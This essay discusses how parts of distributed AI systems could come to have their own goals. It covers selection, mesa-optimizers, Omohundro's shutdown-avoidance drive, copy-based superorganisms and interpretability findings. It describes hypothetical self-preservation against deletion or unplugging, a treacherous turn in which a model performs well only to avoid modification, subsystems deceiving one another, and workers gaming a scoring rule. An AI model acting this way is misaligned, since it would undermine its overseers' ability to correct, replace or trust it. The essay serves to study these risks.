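# How parts of a large distributed intelligence could come to have goals of their own

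## What it means for a part of an intelligence to have goals of its own

A distributed intelligence is a system that solves problems through many parts, each acting mostly on local information. Ant colonies and immune systems are examples, and neither has a central controller. Mitchell's *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems* draws on both for ideas about building artificial intelligence. Brains, large firms and groups of cooperating AI programs also fit the description to varying degrees. Biologists have long asked whether the parts of such a system can come to pursue aims of their own, and whether they would then act to preserve themselves even when the whole system does worse as a result. The same question is newer in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

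How parts of an intelligence could come to have goals of their own depends a good deal on what "goals of their own" means. If we speak loosely of parts "wanting" things, it is easy to find such goals everywhere. An invented example helps make the meaning clear.

### A thousand worker programs

Suppose a utility company forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand with a thousand small programs called workers. Each worker reads a little data (such as the temperature in one district or the shift plan of one factory), exchanges messages with some of the others, and sends a number to a program that combines all the numbers into one forecast. The workers share a fixed computing budget. Every night a script estimates how useful each worker was by rerunning the day's forecast without it and measuring how much worse the forecast gets. The script then deletes the fifty lowest scorers and replaces them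 with copies of the fifty highest, randomly changing a few settings in each copy. This is a form of credit assignment, which means dividing the reward for a joint result among the parts that produced it. The script rewards workers for their measured usefulness, which may differ from their actual usefulness.

The *whole* is the entire distributed intelligence: the workers, combining program and script that the company built to produce an accurate forecast. A *component* is any working part of the whole, whether or not it has a goal. One worker is a component, and so is a cluster of twenty workers that send most of their messages to one another. *The Ants Chapter 9*, which takes its idea of hierarchy from Herbert Simon, gives a usable rule for where one component ends and the next begins: links within a component are much stronger than links between components.

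Most of the workers only multiply a temperature by a constant and pass the product on, so they have no goal in any interesting sense. The worker for the harbour district, however, tries several models each morning, requests more weather data when its errors grow, and drops models that have stopped working. Someone who had never read its code could predict most of what it does by assuming that it aims at low error for the harbour. That makes it a *subagent*, a component whose behaviour is well predicted by treating it as pursuing a goal. Its goal is an *independent goal* if the worker would still pursue it when doing so harms the whole, for instance when its requests for computing time leave too little for the workers that cover the city centre. A component is *self-preserving* if it acts to stay in existence or keep its resources, whether by design, selection or reasoning.

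Three questions apply to genes and ants as well as to programs: whether the part's goal differs from the whole's, whether the part acts to preserve itself, and whether it persists at the whole's expense. The answers can easily differ, although all three are yes in the alarming cases. The harbour worker may have a goal that concerns only the harbour and yet do nothing to stop the script from deleting it. Another worker may share the whole's goal and store a spare copy of itself on a second machine, and if the forecast would fail without that worker, the company should be glad of the copy. A third may have crashed in March and still hold its slice of the budget because the script skips programs that return no score, so it persists at the whole's expense without having any goal.

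### Two routes to self-preservation

Engineers sometimes build in self-preservation, for example by making a program restart itself after a crash. The harder cases are unintended, and they can arise in two quite different ways.

One is selection, the process by which variants that are kept or copied more often become more common. Workers normally pass their raw readings to their neighbours, so that a neighbour can make a rough estimate if one of them drops out. Suppose one of the script's random changes produces a worker that doesn't share its readings. The ordinary forecast is no better, but when the script reruns it without this worker, no neighbour can estimate the missing readings. The result is much worse, so the worker gets a high score. If this makes its lineage grow ten per cent faster each night than the rest, and that advantage holds steady, one such worker in a thousand becomes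 half the population in about 73 nights. The forecast is by then much more fragile, because when one of these workers crashes, its neighbours can't make up for the loss.

Nothing inside that worker represents deletion, scores or the future. Biologists have long known this pattern. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) quotes the botanist Gunnar Östergren, who wrote in 1945 that certain extra chromosomes in plants "need only be useful to themselves". It also quotes Richard Dawkins, who spoke of genes as if they had conscious aims, so long as he could translate this back into respectable terms. The same condition works well for software. If we say "the worker wants to survive", we should be able to translate it into something like "the settings that make it withhold readings are common because they also make the script keep it".

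Calling a worker "self-preserving" should mean more than that it has survived, since after a year every worker still running has survived, including the plain accurate ones. *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream* makes a similar objection about genes. If "selfish" just means "increases in number", then counting the increase cannot confirm that a gene is selfish, because the definition already guarantees it. "Self-preserving" should mean that some behaviour is there *because* it secures retention, and the company can check that by changing the scoring rule. If the script starts to deduct points for withheld readings and the habit of withholding then dwindles over the following weeks, while accuracy stays as common as it was, the old rule was sustaining the habit.

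The other route is reasoning. Suppose the harbour worker is a planner that predicts what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best serves low error for the harbour over the coming year. Suppose it also has access to the script's deletion rule. Plans in which the script deletes it in April do worse than plans in which it keeps running, because once deleted it can no longer correct anything. "Stay above the cut" therefore becomes one of its subgoals, although nobody put it there and the worker doesn't value its own existence for its own sake. It may then stay above the cut by forecasting better or by withholding readings, whichever takes less effort.

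The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) made this argument with a chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot's only goal is to win games against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so if it maximises expected wins, it acquires the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. The argument assumes, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* states, that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. The conclusion is weaker when this assumption is false. For example, a harbour worker that expects to be replaced by a better forecaster with the same goal has reason to let the script delete it. Omohundro noted that losing one copy of a system matters less when many are running, but he thought each copy would usually still protect itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

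The routes have different requirements and different results. Selection needs copying, variation and time, but the workers can be very simple. Reasoning needs a worker that can connect actions with outcomes, a capacity that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists among its conditions for "functional agency", but it can happen in one worker on the first day, without copying. If the company abolished deletion and told the workers, the planner would have no further reason to withhold its readings and would stop the same day, while the worker produced by selection would carry on as before.

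That difference matches a definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), where an agent is roughly a system that would change its way of choosing if its choices had different effects. The planner meets this definition, but the withholding worker alone does not. The paper also considers a thermostat, which would not adapt if someone turned the heater into a cooler. Its designers, had they known, would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, the withholding worker and the nightly script together count as an agent, and in selection cases much of the goal-directedness is in the copying process rather than in the part.

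The routes can also merge. According to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, it is efficient for genes to define goals and let the animal choose its actions during its life. Likewise, a script that selects for long enough might come to favour workers that pursue retention flexibly over workers with one fixed trick. It would then have produced what alignment theorists call a mesa-optimizer, a component that was found by a search process and that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Selection may also work against such workers if it acts between whole systems too, and the company scraps forecasters that have become fragile.

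### What is easily mistaken for a subagent

A faulty component can do as much damage as a selfish one. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) had to separate the two to design services, such as shared backup, that run on computers with many different owners. In their model, a "rational" node departs from the protocol if and only if doing so increases its net benefit, while a "Byzantine" node may depart from it in any way and for any reason. A worker that reports Fahrenheit as Celsius because of a bug is Byzantine, since penalising it would not make the error less frequent. The line is less clear in practice, because the Byzantine group also includes nodes that optimise for a utility function unknown to the designers, so a part with a strange enough goal looks broken from outside.

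The withholding worker blurs the line in another way. It began as a copying accident, and while it has only one trick, saying it has a goal adds little to a description of the trick. Attributing a goal becomes useful once a lineage has picked up many habits that all happen to secure retention, because someone who assumes the goal can then predict the next habit.

A *component with a narrow assigned task* can look stubborn without having a rival aim. During a power cut, the worker that estimates demand from temperature keeps reporting high demand because temperature is all it reads. The harbour worker does pursue a goal, but that need not put it in conflict with anything. On Omohundro's account, a well-run whole moves resources among its subsystems until an extra unit would add the same benefit in each, which sometimes leaves less for the harbour. A worker with a narrow task would work with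 whatever it gets, while one with an independent goal might inflate its reported needs to get the budget back. A worker that harms the whole only because nobody gave it any information about the whole is harder to classify. It meets the letter of the definition, but the sensible first step is to supply the information, or withdraw the task, and see whether the behaviour stops.

The hardest mistake to rule out is taking a *convenient description of a complicated whole* for a real part with its own goals. Say the forecast runs high before every holiday, and the analysts start to talk about "the cautious faction" among the workers. There may be no such faction. The bias could come from how the combining program rounds, plus a hundred small errors in the same direction.

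*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is so easy to attribute goals to a system. Any system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. The paper argues that before calling something an agent, an observer must decide where its boundary runs, which variables count as possible causes of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. It holds that each of these choices is arbitrary and that whether something counts as an agent always depends on them.

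*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency then becomes a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The objection has some force against frame-dependence as a theory of what agency is. It has less force against the working definition of a subagent, which requires only that treating a part as goal-directed predicts its behavior well. The analysts choose which workers to count as the cautious faction, but that choice doesn't determine what happens when they switch those workers off. If the forecast still runs high, the workers were a faction only in a figurative sense.

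*Selection processes for subagents* lists training pressures that might produce several agent-like modules inside one neural network, but acknowledges that the concept of a subagent may not correspond to a real division, even in the human brain.

### One ant colony, several descriptions

Ant colonies show that a system can have more than one good description. For *Rules of supply and demand regulate recruitment to food*, Cassill (2003) filmed small groups of hungry fire ants after giving them sugar water of different strengths. Scouts returned to the nest, briefly displayed food to advertise the find, and tried to lead others out. The others sampled the food and followed or resisted, depending on its quality, how hungry they were, and whether they already had work. Cassill describes this as supply and demand, which the ants settle in face-to-face encounters.

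In his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed toward nutrition, reproduction and protection. In his account, the queen and the virgin males and females correspond to the reproductive cells, and the sterile workers and soldiers to the rest of the body.

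Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) treat the ant colony as a decision-maker in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*. They fitted ants with radio tags and used automatic doors so that no ant could visit both a good nest site and a poor one. The colonies still moved quickly and accurately, which means that the colony compared the sites even though no individual ant did.

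All three descriptions are fair and compatible, because each predicts something the others leave out: who follows a scout, how a colony grows and reproduces, and which nest it picks. None of them settles whether an ant has a goal that differs from the colony's. The market description would fit just as well if every ant's response to hunger and food quality served the colony perfectly. The organism description leaves room for conflict, since Wheeler himself described parasitic queens that get the workers of another species to adopt them and raise their young. Calling an AI system "a market" or "a single mind" doesn't answer the three questions either.

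### What kinds of evidence could settle the matter

Arguments from premises about planning or training can show that a part with its own goals is possible, and critics can see which premise to dispute, but such arguments can't show how often the premises hold. Researchers can use mathematical models of selection to calculate how large an advantage a part needs and how much harm to the whole would cancel it, provided they can measure those quantities in a real system.

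*Observation of organisms* can show that parts sometimes spread at the whole's expense, and what keeps them in check. This evidence is directly relevant to the selection route but hardly relevant to the reasoning route, because genes do not plan. *Ecological models* describe what happens when many kinds of things compete for the same resources. They can help explain which parts persist, but an ecosystem has no builder and no assigned goal, so it is unclear what "at the whole's expense" would mean there.

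*Experiments with programs* allow intervention, which the other sources mostly do not. A researcher can change the scoring rule, the payments in an internal market or the cost of copying, run the system again, and see whether the behaviour follows the change. This kind of test closely fits Kenton and colleagues' definition. But small artificial worlds may lack whatever matters in large ones.

*Records of AI agents at work* come from systems of realistic size and skill, and can show that something happened in practice, not only in a model. It is harder to infer goals from them. *From personas to intentions* points out that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives. When agents write out their reasoning, investigators have more evidence than the actions alone, but they still cannot tell from a log of one history what the agents would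 have done if the consequences had been different.

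## Arguments that a mind built from parts will contain parts with other aims

Intelligence has to be built from parts that are not themselves intelligent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent built this way can have adversaries inside it as well as outside. The paper calls the task of keeping the parts from working against one another "subsystem alignment", and describes three ways a designer could unintentionally end up with an agent whose parts conflict: subgoals, pointers and search. Subgoals and pointers come from delegating part of the job to a component. Search involves trying many candidates and keeping whatever scores well.

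### Delegating part of a job

An agent that builds houses will probably split up the work, and one piece will be the stairs. If it starts a subagent that cares only about stairs, that subagent has no reason to leave any timber for the roof. Demski and Garrabrant would like the subagent to care about stairs only in the context of houses. But a subagent that knew and cared about everything that makes a good house would be a second house-builder, and the first would have saved no work by starting it. So the agent has to leave some of its goal out of the instructions, which creates a risk that the subagent will work against the part left out.

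A pointer is whatever connects the small goal to the large one. Since the agent can't hand over the whole goal, it typically relies on an estimate of how well the subagent is doing, and that estimate can rise even when the subagent does no better. Demski and Garrabrant ask how one could tell a subsystem to do X rather than to convince the wider system that it is doing X. The electricity company's withholding workers got their high scores through this kind of gap between estimated and actual performance, as did a rule in the discovery program Eurisko that took credit for other rules' finds.

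Their example is a deliberately crude agent with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem aims at accurate beliefs. The instrumental subsystem chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may raise its reported success more easily by fooling the epistemic subsystem than by succeeding. This can happen without a change in either subsystem's goal. The design lacks what Garrabrant calls robustness to relative scale, because it relies on the two subsystems being about equally capable.

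Designs can also fail when the entire system gets better or worse at optimising. For example, a system might be safe if it learned human values very precisely, but less safe the rougher its approximation. Relative scale, or how capable the parts are compared with one another, matters most for subsystems. Generative adversarial networks are an example engineers already know, and one that involves no deception. One network learns to produce (say) fake photographs while another learns to tell them from real ones. If either gets too far ahead, the training signal disappears and learning stalls. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them without a strong account of why it always can.

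*Embedded Agency* doesn't present the two-subsystem agent as a forecast. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier version of the same argument, a reader asked how an epistemic subsystem could ever be too strong. Garrabrant described one that slightly distorts its map of the world to gain more control, then uses that control to make the world easier to predict. He also called this scenario "pretty unrealistic", and thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to pursue exactly what its programmers had specified for one part. *Embedded Agency* expresses little worry about delegation in general, at least when a human designs the whole subsystem or an AI sets the subgoal explicitly. It expresses more worry about systems that fall back on trial and error once nobody knows how to split the problem any further.

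### Search that finds another searcher

It is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system. If the problem is rich enough and the search is strong enough, what the program finds may itself be searching for something.

The older name for a part that develops its own goals is an optimization daemon. According to Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an undated entry in an online reference work on alignment, a flexible system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer. For example, natural selection optimized DNA for replication, and in one case the DNA came to specify brains that pursue goals. These goals at first matched reproductive fitness well, but the match became unreliable after brains began to share ideas and their abilities grew rapidly. In the entry's hypothetical AI case, an advanced AI heavily optimizes one of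 its own internal systems until a daemon takes over, with the goal of maximizing something that used to correlate with available memory.

Arbital gives four conditions and wants at least one of them to hold wherever anything applies optimization pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create a daemon, and the developers know this reliably.
- The space of solutions is too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the search. Arbital's example is a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
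- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating mechanisms outside itself that reason.
- The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, including the same shutdown button.

The first two conditions are hard to maintain with capable AI. According to the entry, every system of its day seemed to meet the first, though it may not have been possible to know this. The example for the second doesn't cover today's large language models, which have dozens of layers and read back their own output. The third and fourth depend on the AI's own competence and good behaviour, and guaranteeing the fourth would require solving much of the alignment problem.

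In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the term "mesa-optimizer" to replace "daemon", which they found misleading and too anthropomorphic. They define an optimizer by its inner workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search, although the person who designed it was one. In machine learning, the *base optimizer* is the training process, which adjusts a network to do well on the *base objective*. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective that guides its search is the *mesa-objective*.

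Hubinger and colleagues write that in deep learning, a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a subagent that has emerged inside it. The mismatch they describe is between a training process and the network it produces, and it becomes a conflict between whole and part only if that network is a component of something larger. The forecasting company's nightly script is a base optimizer, and a worker that has come to plan is both a mesa-optimizer and a part. A single language model answering a question is not a part in this sense. Their argument therefore supports the claim that a network may have a goal its trainers didn't intend, but doesn't by itself show that one region of the network has a goal the rest lacks.

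Why would training produce a search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. An environment has *N* different situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training can apply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to give the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself, and training has to spread the remainder over all *N* situations. The network, by contrast, can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

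(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest.

As an invented example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With 10 situations the best *x* is 5, so the network's own search supplies 5 bits out of about 1,000, and nearly everything it does is pre-tuned habit. With 100 situations the best *x* is 50, and search supplies 50 bits out of 125. With 1,000 situations training should devote its whole budget to search, which supplies 100 bits where habits alone would have supplied 10. The paper acknowledges that the model makes many questionable assumptions. It also notes that the model leaves out an obstacle. Training moves in small steps, so it can reach a search procedure only if the half-built versions already help.

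### Why the learned objective tends to be a cheap stand-in

Training adjusts a network based almost entirely on its outputs, not its objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network learns to find its way to doors in mazes where every door is red. It may come to aim for doors or for red things, and observers can't tell which from its behaviour until it encounters a blue door.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that proxy objectives are likely to be common, partly because they save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain doesn't need to. Proxies can also be shorter to encode. Many wrong objectives fit the training data and few right ones do, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler than any right one. Training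 also improves each piece of a network given the other pieces it already has. Modelling how a proxy affects the base objective helps a network little until it can model how its own actions affect the proxy, so it is likely to become competent at the proxy first. Penalising long computations makes a mesa-optimizer less likely to arise, but if one arises anyway, the same penalty favours a proxy that takes little computation.

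Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A mesa-optimizer has to simplify the problem, because repeating the original search would be pointless. If the base optimizer's goal is pizza, the mesa-optimizer's goal may be kneading dough. As in the stairs problem, the simplification leaves something out, but here nobody decided what.

These arguments don't show that a stand-in is harmful while conditions stay as they were in training, or that a mesa-optimizer would try to preserve itself. To explain how it might, Demski and Garrabrant use what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn: a mesa-optimizer that becomes aware of the base optimizer may do well on the base objective purely in order to be kept, while it looks for signs that training is over. They doubt that testing alone could rule this out. Among programs of a given length that print 1 for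 a while and then, disastrously, print 0, the longest wait before the 0 grows faster with the program's length than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible amount of testing is enough. This result is about arbitrary programs that nobody can read, and they grant that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code.

### How much the argument assumes

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* that the argument seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. A subagent could pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies. When writing a post, for example, Shah aims to make it good and rarely thinks about how it serves any larger goal, but doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible. Shah suggested that the subgoal may have a built-in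 time limit, or that an unusual strategy may prompt a check against the larger goals. Developers can also impose such limits on whole AI systems by resetting and supervising copies.

The objection is strong against subgoals that somebody sets, since whoever sets a goal can also limit it. It is weaker against goals that arise through search, because nobody writes limits into a mesa-objective. Training on short, bounded tasks might well produce bounded objectives, but those limits would also have to persist outside training.

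A more radical reply is that the parts needn't be agents at all. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection themselves, noting that a house-builder can search over possible staircases without making anything that cares about stairs. They answer that powerful mesa-optimizers will have an incentive to become agentic. That seems right for a part that already optimises powerfully over a rich space, but it gives little reason to expect agency from a routine that compares staircases and returns the best one.

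In the same discussion, the commenter nostalgebraist described machine learning models from ordinary office work that can only choose which items to show a user. Nostalgebraist argued that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't do much harm through that output channel, and that a subsystem often needs no wider one. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, replied that if designers can't pass on the full objective to a subsystem, the problem remains however intelligent the subsystem is. I think both are right, because a narrow channel limits the harm a mismatch in objectives can do but doesn't remove the mismatch.

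The steps of the argument require different conditions. Delegation alone is enough for the stairs problem and for badly chosen pointers, and both can occur as soon as a system starts running. Fooling the epistemic subsystem requires delegation and another part that can work out how that subsystem forms its beliefs. Mesa-optimizers and their easily computed objectives require selection, in a loose sense that includes ordinary network training, which repeatedly adjusts one network rather than copying the best of many. A treacherous turn requires selection to produce a system that also reasons about its own training.

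### Committees, superagents and pools

Other theorists treat having several goals in one system as normal, and sometimes as useful. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, began with theorems under which, roughly, a system either maximises a single numerical score, called a utility function, or wastes resources. Wentworth argued that these theorems overlook the possibility that a system has no preference between two options and keeps whichever it has.

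A committee of two owns a plain cheese pizza, and either member can veto a swap. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They would swap the plain pizza for a pepperoni one, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. They would then refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member would veto it. If they had started with mushroom, the second member would have vetoed pepperoni. From either position they would accept a pizza with both toppings. The committee never pays for a series of swaps that returns it to the pizza it started with, so nobody can exploit it that way, yet no utility function over toppings describes it. Equal scores for pepperoni and mushroom wouldn't explain the vetoes, since an indifferent owner would swap them freely.

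Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. A market works similarly, because each trader refuses trades that would make them worse off. Wentworth guessed that human behaviour, too, is more like a negotiation among several optimizers than the work of one.

Four years later Wentworth withdrew the central claim because the committee model had left out contracts between members. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains this with another pizza example. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Sometimes someone offers them a random pizza in exchange for the one they have. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although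 both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before the offers start, they can agree that each will give up the relevant veto with some probability, and they can choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. In the post, pepperoni is worth one point more than mushroom to each of them, so shifting ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni gives each a gain of 0.1 points.

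If members keep making such deals, the committee comes to act like one agent with one utility function. The argument assumes that members can bind themselves and that they expect the same offers. Where it holds, subagents tend to merge, which makes internal conflict less of a worry. But the veto rules out the worrying case, in which one member gains at another's expense, whereas the withholding workers needed nobody's consent. The committee may also be only a convenient description, like the analysts' "cautious faction".

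In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an interview conducted by the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit calls for a theory of agents composed of other agents. Kulveit calls such an agent a superagent if it is useful to treat both layers as agents, as with a corporation and its departments. The theory should be scale-free, meaning that it represents agents at every level by the same kind of mathematical object. It should be able to describe conflicts between layers, including harmful cases in which the superagent gains agency at the expense of its subagents. Kulveit also hopes that it could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, and Kulveit prefers an arrangement in which the different desires trust the whole.

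Richard Ngo has also pursued a scale-free theory, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) work out a formal version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the agent expects and what it favours. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to it. To combine subagents, they multiply the subagents' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to a power that reflects the subagent's weight, and rescale the products to sum to one. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

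Two subagents with different distributions can both benefit from being combined only if there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose both assign 90 per cent to outcome C, while the first assigns 8 per cent to A and 2 per cent to B, and the second does the reverse. With equal weights, the combination assigns about 91.8 per cent to C and 4.1 per cent to each of the others. Each subagent's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because the combination puts more probability on the outcome they both favour. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of subagents, no choice of weights makes every subagent better off.

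The theory makes precise how parts with different aims can all gain from forming a whole, but it doesn't identify the parts. Nearly every language model ends by adding up contributions to a score for each possible next word, and any way of splitting that sum yields a set of "subagents" in the theory's sense. One network can therefore be split into subagents in a great many ways, most of which would probably yield no new predictions about its behaviour.

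### What researchers have found inside trained models

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found something close to it in at least one small network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in planner. They found its plans in particular channels of its memory, where high activity at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in a certain direction. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last steps. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate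 fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to 37 other channels.

Whether this network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented objective", but it certainly does something like planning. When two path segments conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Parts of a network can compete in this way without being subagents. All the segments here help solve the same puzzle, and the researchers describe nothing that protects a losing segment from suppression.

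*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient training, which changes a network in small steps, can produce a depth-first search in a transformer when the worked examples are suitably chosen. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. A version with *k* layers looks ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is 9 for six layers and 17 for seven.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) report the finding that sounds most like a mind full of subagents. They studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. Both models reason at length before they answer, and they posed and answered questions, switched perspective, and reconciled conflicting views far more often than ordinary chat models did. Another AI model divided each text into distinct voices. For one chemistry problem it identified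 five, including a sceptical checker and a voice that recalled similar reactions.

The exchanges seem to help. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the model questioned and contradicted itself more. They also trained a separate small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers and formatting. Self-questioning and conflict between perspectives increased anyway, and by step 120 the judge could distinguish two personas, which referred to themselves as "we".

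It is less clear what the voices are. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This shows that the judge can find speakers where they exist, but not that a model's reasoning contains any. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, and they didn't test whether any voice has a goal of its own. Training rewarded the entire answer rather than individual voices, so a voice that tended to appear in successful answers could have become more common without contributing to them, making it a free rider. Removing voices one at a time would be a way to test for this.

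Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, draw the most optimistic conclusion from this work, which two of them co-authored. In their view "conflict is not a bug but a resource". They imagine an agent that starts an internal society to solve a hard problem. Its members start smaller societies for the subproblems, and all of these collapse once the problem is solved. They propose institutions with defined roles to keep larger populations of agents in order, much as a courtroom works regardless of who the judge is. But this assumes that the societies will dissolve on time. A member that tries to preserve itself might not, and no one has been able to observe that in the voices within a single piece of reasoning.

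Researchers who test directly for goals have mostly tested whole agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal representations. The agent coped well with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The paper also cautions that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal.

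None of these studies shows a part of a network with an independent goal. To show one, researchers would have to locate a component, predict its behaviour from an assumed goal, and then find situations in which it still pursues that goal while the model as a whole does worse. The Sokoban study suggests that locating a component is feasible, at least in small networks. By editing the channels for box movements, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different move of their choosing in about 86 per cent of attempts.

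## Arguments that copies of one system would stay united

Delegation and search can give the parts of a system different goals from the start. But a company can build a large system from copies of one trained model, and those copies start with the same goals. Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that this would remove one of the main limits on how large an organisation can grow. Among people, the work of coordination grows faster than headcount, and much of it arises because people want different things. They hide information, audit one another and spend effort on looking loyal. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all of that work would disappear. Purely on efficiency grounds, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy.

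### Copies that favour themselves

Copies with identical goals can still have conflicting interests. Suppose the electricity company runs two copies of the harbour worker, each with the goal "keep me running", and can keep only one. Although their code is identical, each copy does best if the company deletes the other.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered how copies might come to have goals of their own in the case of emulations, programs that would reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. An employer could save an emulation's state when it is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy once it finishes. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold. It would also keep loyalties constant, because no copy would run long enough to change much. But the scheme needs copies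 that accept deletion. Shulman called a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism".

Some people might accept those terms. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question was about one's own future self, whereas a copy running alongside is more like a sibling. Still, even an emulation that cares only about its future selves has a reason to make them care about one another. If A is about to become B and C, and cares about both equally, A's wishes are probably best served if B and C each care about the other as much as about themselves.

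Shulman also expected competition to favour superorganisms, since a more productive group could outbid self-concerned emulations for computing power. Such selection acts between groups and favours united ones. Shulman warned that the same competition could push groups into changes that raise output but risk altering their members' values.

Designers of new AI systems can prevent conflict between copies more easily, because they can try to give every copy a goal about the world instead of about itself. Two workers that both aim at an accurate harbour forecast have no conflicting goals. Omohundro expected such copies to doubt one another's commitment. Thorough tests on one saved state would also reduce those doubts, since the results would apply to every fresh copy.

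### Keeping one goal for a very long time

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most complete argument that a large AI system could stay faithful to one goal. They imagine an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that somebody has already worked out how to give an AI the intended goal.

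The argument for unity starts with error correction. Computers store data as discrete digits, so a system can repair small damage exactly, either by comparing several copies or by adding check digits that let it find and correct errors. It can protect a calculation in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the machines per step. Keeping copies in many places protects against earthquakes and fires.

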